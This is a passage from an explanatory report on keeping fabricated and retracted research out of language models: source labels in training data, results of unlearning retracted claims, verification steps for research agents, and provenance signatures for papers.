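A local check would help more than either rule. Suppose librarians find printed copies of all 12 genuine articles on the plant and two fabricated ones published in a real journal. If those 14 return to full weight and the other six, all fabricated, stay at a quarter weight, the fabricated share falls from 40% to 23%. Checking all 3,250 flagged articles at 160 a month would take one person about 20 months. A national library might be able to fund that, and other developers could reuse the results. No published experiment seems to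 have compared these policies on a real national literature.

### Telling a model where its text came from

Source labels let a developer keep doubtful text while giving the model a way to tell it apart from better text. A label can be as simple as a web address at the start of each document. A 15-token address adds little computation, since it lengthens a 6,000-token article by 0.25% and a 300-token abstract by 5%.

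Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) with biographies of made-up people. Some people appeared many times in the training text, so the model could learn about them. The other seven-eighths of the text was junk that described a vast number of people who each appeared too rarely to learn about. With the useful biographies repeated the same number of times, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of about 20. Starting every useful biography with the same marker recovered much of the loss, although nothing in the training text explained the marker.

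In this experiment the junk crowded out the useful facts but did not contradict them, whereas fabricated trials can contradict genuine ones. *Implicit Meta-learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024) is more relevant to that problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements that carried one of two random tags. One tag marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training examples, and the other marked statements that did not. When the models later trained on new statements, they made more use of those with the reliable tag.

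Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested labels at a larger scale in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put web addresses in front of documents for most of the training, then removed them near the end so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the performance of one trained without the addresses on standard tests, using a third less data. Those tests measured general ability, and the researchers did not examine whether labels protect a model from fabricated papers.

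Labels may work worst in the parts of regional scholarship that most need them. A model can learn that a source is unreliable only if the source's claims conflict with something else in the corpus, and few other documents discuss a topic such as a local plant. A faculty journal with 40 articles may also be too small for the model to learn whether it is reliable. A broader label, such as "not in Scopus", would have plenty of examples, but the model might learn to treat honest regional journals as unreliable because they share a label with predatory ones.

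### Removing a claim after training

Retraining a large model after every retraction would be far too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove particular claims from a trained model. One candidate would be bixonimania, an invented disease that models have treated as real.

The study of claim removal, published in August 2026, covered 438 claims from 245 papers, including 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. The researchers wrote several questions about each claim and split them into two sets. They trained a model to stop answering one set correctly, then tested it on the other. If the model had lost the claim itself, it should fail on both. The model was supposed to keep claims from papers that the target papers cited, so the researchers tested those too.

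The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the retracted papers. Gradient difference raises a model's error on answers it should forget and lowers its error on answers it should keep. Negative preference optimization trains the model to treat the unwanted answer as a bad response, and the version used here also included text the model should keep.

| Model and method | Questions used for removal | Other questions on the same claims | Claims to keep, from cited papers | General knowledge exam |
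|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama, negative preference optimization | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference mostly taught the models to fail the questions they had trained on. When asked reworded versions, they still gave the retracted claim. Negative preference optimization affected answers to both the original and reworded questions, but Llama also lost nearly 14 points on the general exam and 17 on the claims it was supposed to keep.

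The 12.8% accuracy looks too low for ordinary forgetting. The questions were true-or-false, multiple-choice and similar types, so a model guessing at random would probably get at least a quarter of them right. Llama seems to have learned to avoid the correct answer, or to answer badly in general, instead of forgetting the claim.

The researchers conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the claims behind them. However, some forgetting carried over between question sets. When they used the second set of questions for removal with gradient difference, OLMo's accuracy on the first set fell from 87.9% to 54.9%. Larger models might also behave differently.

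The researchers spent about $37 on model calls to build the questions, so money isn't the main obstacle. Someone still has to know which claims to remove, and removing them could do more damage to related knowledge when the literature is small. If a model learned about a local crop from only a handful of papers, removing one claim might disrupt much of its other information about that crop.

### Checks a research agent can make

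A research agent is a program that uses a language model to search, read and write a report with little supervision. It can avoid many of these problems by checking sources when it uses them, regardless of what the model learned in training. Ordinary code should do as many of these checks as possible, because code gives the same result every time and the model may not follow an instruction.

1. **Resolve the identifier.** Code looks up the DOI and compares the title, authors, journal and year with the reference. If there is no DOI, the agent searches national indexes and library catalogues.
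2. **Open the source.** The agent reads the article itself and never relies on another paper's description of it.
3. **Check the retraction status.** Code looks up the DOI and title in OpenAlex or the Retraction Watch data.
4. **Find the passage.** The agent copies the sentences that support its claim, code confirms that they appear in the source, and a separate model judges whether they support the claim.
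5. **Ignore citation counts for works it cannot open.** Forty papers can cite an article that nobody wrote.

A failed lookup in the first step should count as "not found" rather than "fabricated". Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. The checker matched 93 and flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real. Blank DOIs explained the three worst results from Undermind.

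Suppose a user asks whether tea made from the local plant lowers blood pressure. The agent finds five sources, all invented for this example.

| Source | Result of the checks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 study in a faculty journal, no DOI | The national index lists it; the scan opens and reports no change in 40 patients | Cites it as evidence of no effect |
| 2021 trial in an international journal | The DOI works, but the journal retracted the trial in 2024 | Mentions the retraction and does not count the trial |
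| 2022 trial | The DOI works and the text opens, but the trial was on rats | Cites it only as a result in rats |
| 2020 review with 43 citations | Only other papers' reference lists mention it | Leaves it out and tells the user it could not find it |
| 2019 trial on Zenodo | The DOI works, the text opens, and 60 patients improved; somebody registered the DOI in March 2026 | Reports the gap in dates and asks a person to look for the original issue |

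Without the checks, an agent might count four sources in favour of the tea and one against. After them, it has one small study that found no effect and one trial that a person still needs to examine.

The Zenodo trial would pass all five checks even if somebody had invented its patients. The only reason for doubt is the gap between the dates, and an honest late upload would leave the same gap. The checks establish that a source exists and supports the agent's claim, but they can't show that the research took place.

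Most of the lookups are free, and reading takes most of the computing time. Forty articles of 10,000 tokens each come to 400,000 tokens, compared with perhaps 12,000 for their abstracts. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is also the least reliable step. Tay describes a tool, SemanticCite, that classifies claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or uncertain, but warns that no method can guarantee a faithful summary.

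The second step could do the most harm in small literatures. Many regional articles exist only in print, so an agent that silently dropped every work it couldn't open would write its reports mainly from open-access English papers. The agent should instead list the works it found in a catalogue but could not read, so that the user can ask a librarian for them. No study seems to have tested the whole sequence, but parts of it have support. Link testing worked for Rao and colleagues, and OpenAlex flags nearly all retracted papers.

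### Provenance records and signatures

Each of these measures works better if the dataset includes a record of where each document came from. A DOI, web address and download date fit in 200 bytes, so records for 40 million papers would take only eight gigabytes. With these records, a dataset builder could apply later retractions, label sources and separate a hijacked journal from the real one.

Scholarly publishing already has several partial standards for such records. DOI records name the organization that registered a work and the date. ORCID gives researchers permanent identifiers, although anyone can create one. NISO, a US standards body, issued recommendations in 2024 on how publishers should mark retracted papers and share that information. PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a general vocabulary for describing who made a document, from what and by what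 process. C2PA, an industry standard used mainly for photographs and video, attaches a signed history to a file. None of them yet gives corpus builders a single reliable history of each article.

A digital signature makes such a record harder to forge. The publisher's software computes a short code, called a hash, from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. Changing a single word changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches.

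A valid signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that a trial took place. A publisher will sign a fabricated paper if its reviewers miss the fraud. DOIs have the same limit, since the Zenodo records under invented authors have real ones.

Signatures may still be useful for longer than clues in the writing. Michał Brzozowski, who traced the invented authors, told Maiberg that their names may soon stop showing which model wrote a text, because other models are learning the names from the web.

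Topaz and colleagues want search indexes to attach integrity information to each paper's record, so that later users can see warnings. Warnings about references confirmed as fabricated would help later readers and corpus builders. But if an index flagged every reference it couldn't match, databases that copied its records would spread false accusations against honest regional papers. Indexes would need to separate confirmed fabrications from works they could not find, and give authors a way to correct mistakes.

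Requiring signatures could also favour hijackers over the real journal. The Romanian cell biology journal appeared in print, while its hijackers ran a website. If a certificate authority checked only who controlled a web address, the hijackers could obtain a valid key for their site and sign every article, while the real journal's articles would have no signature. National libraries could prevent this by confirming which address, if any, belongs to each journal, and by signing records for journals that publish only on paper.
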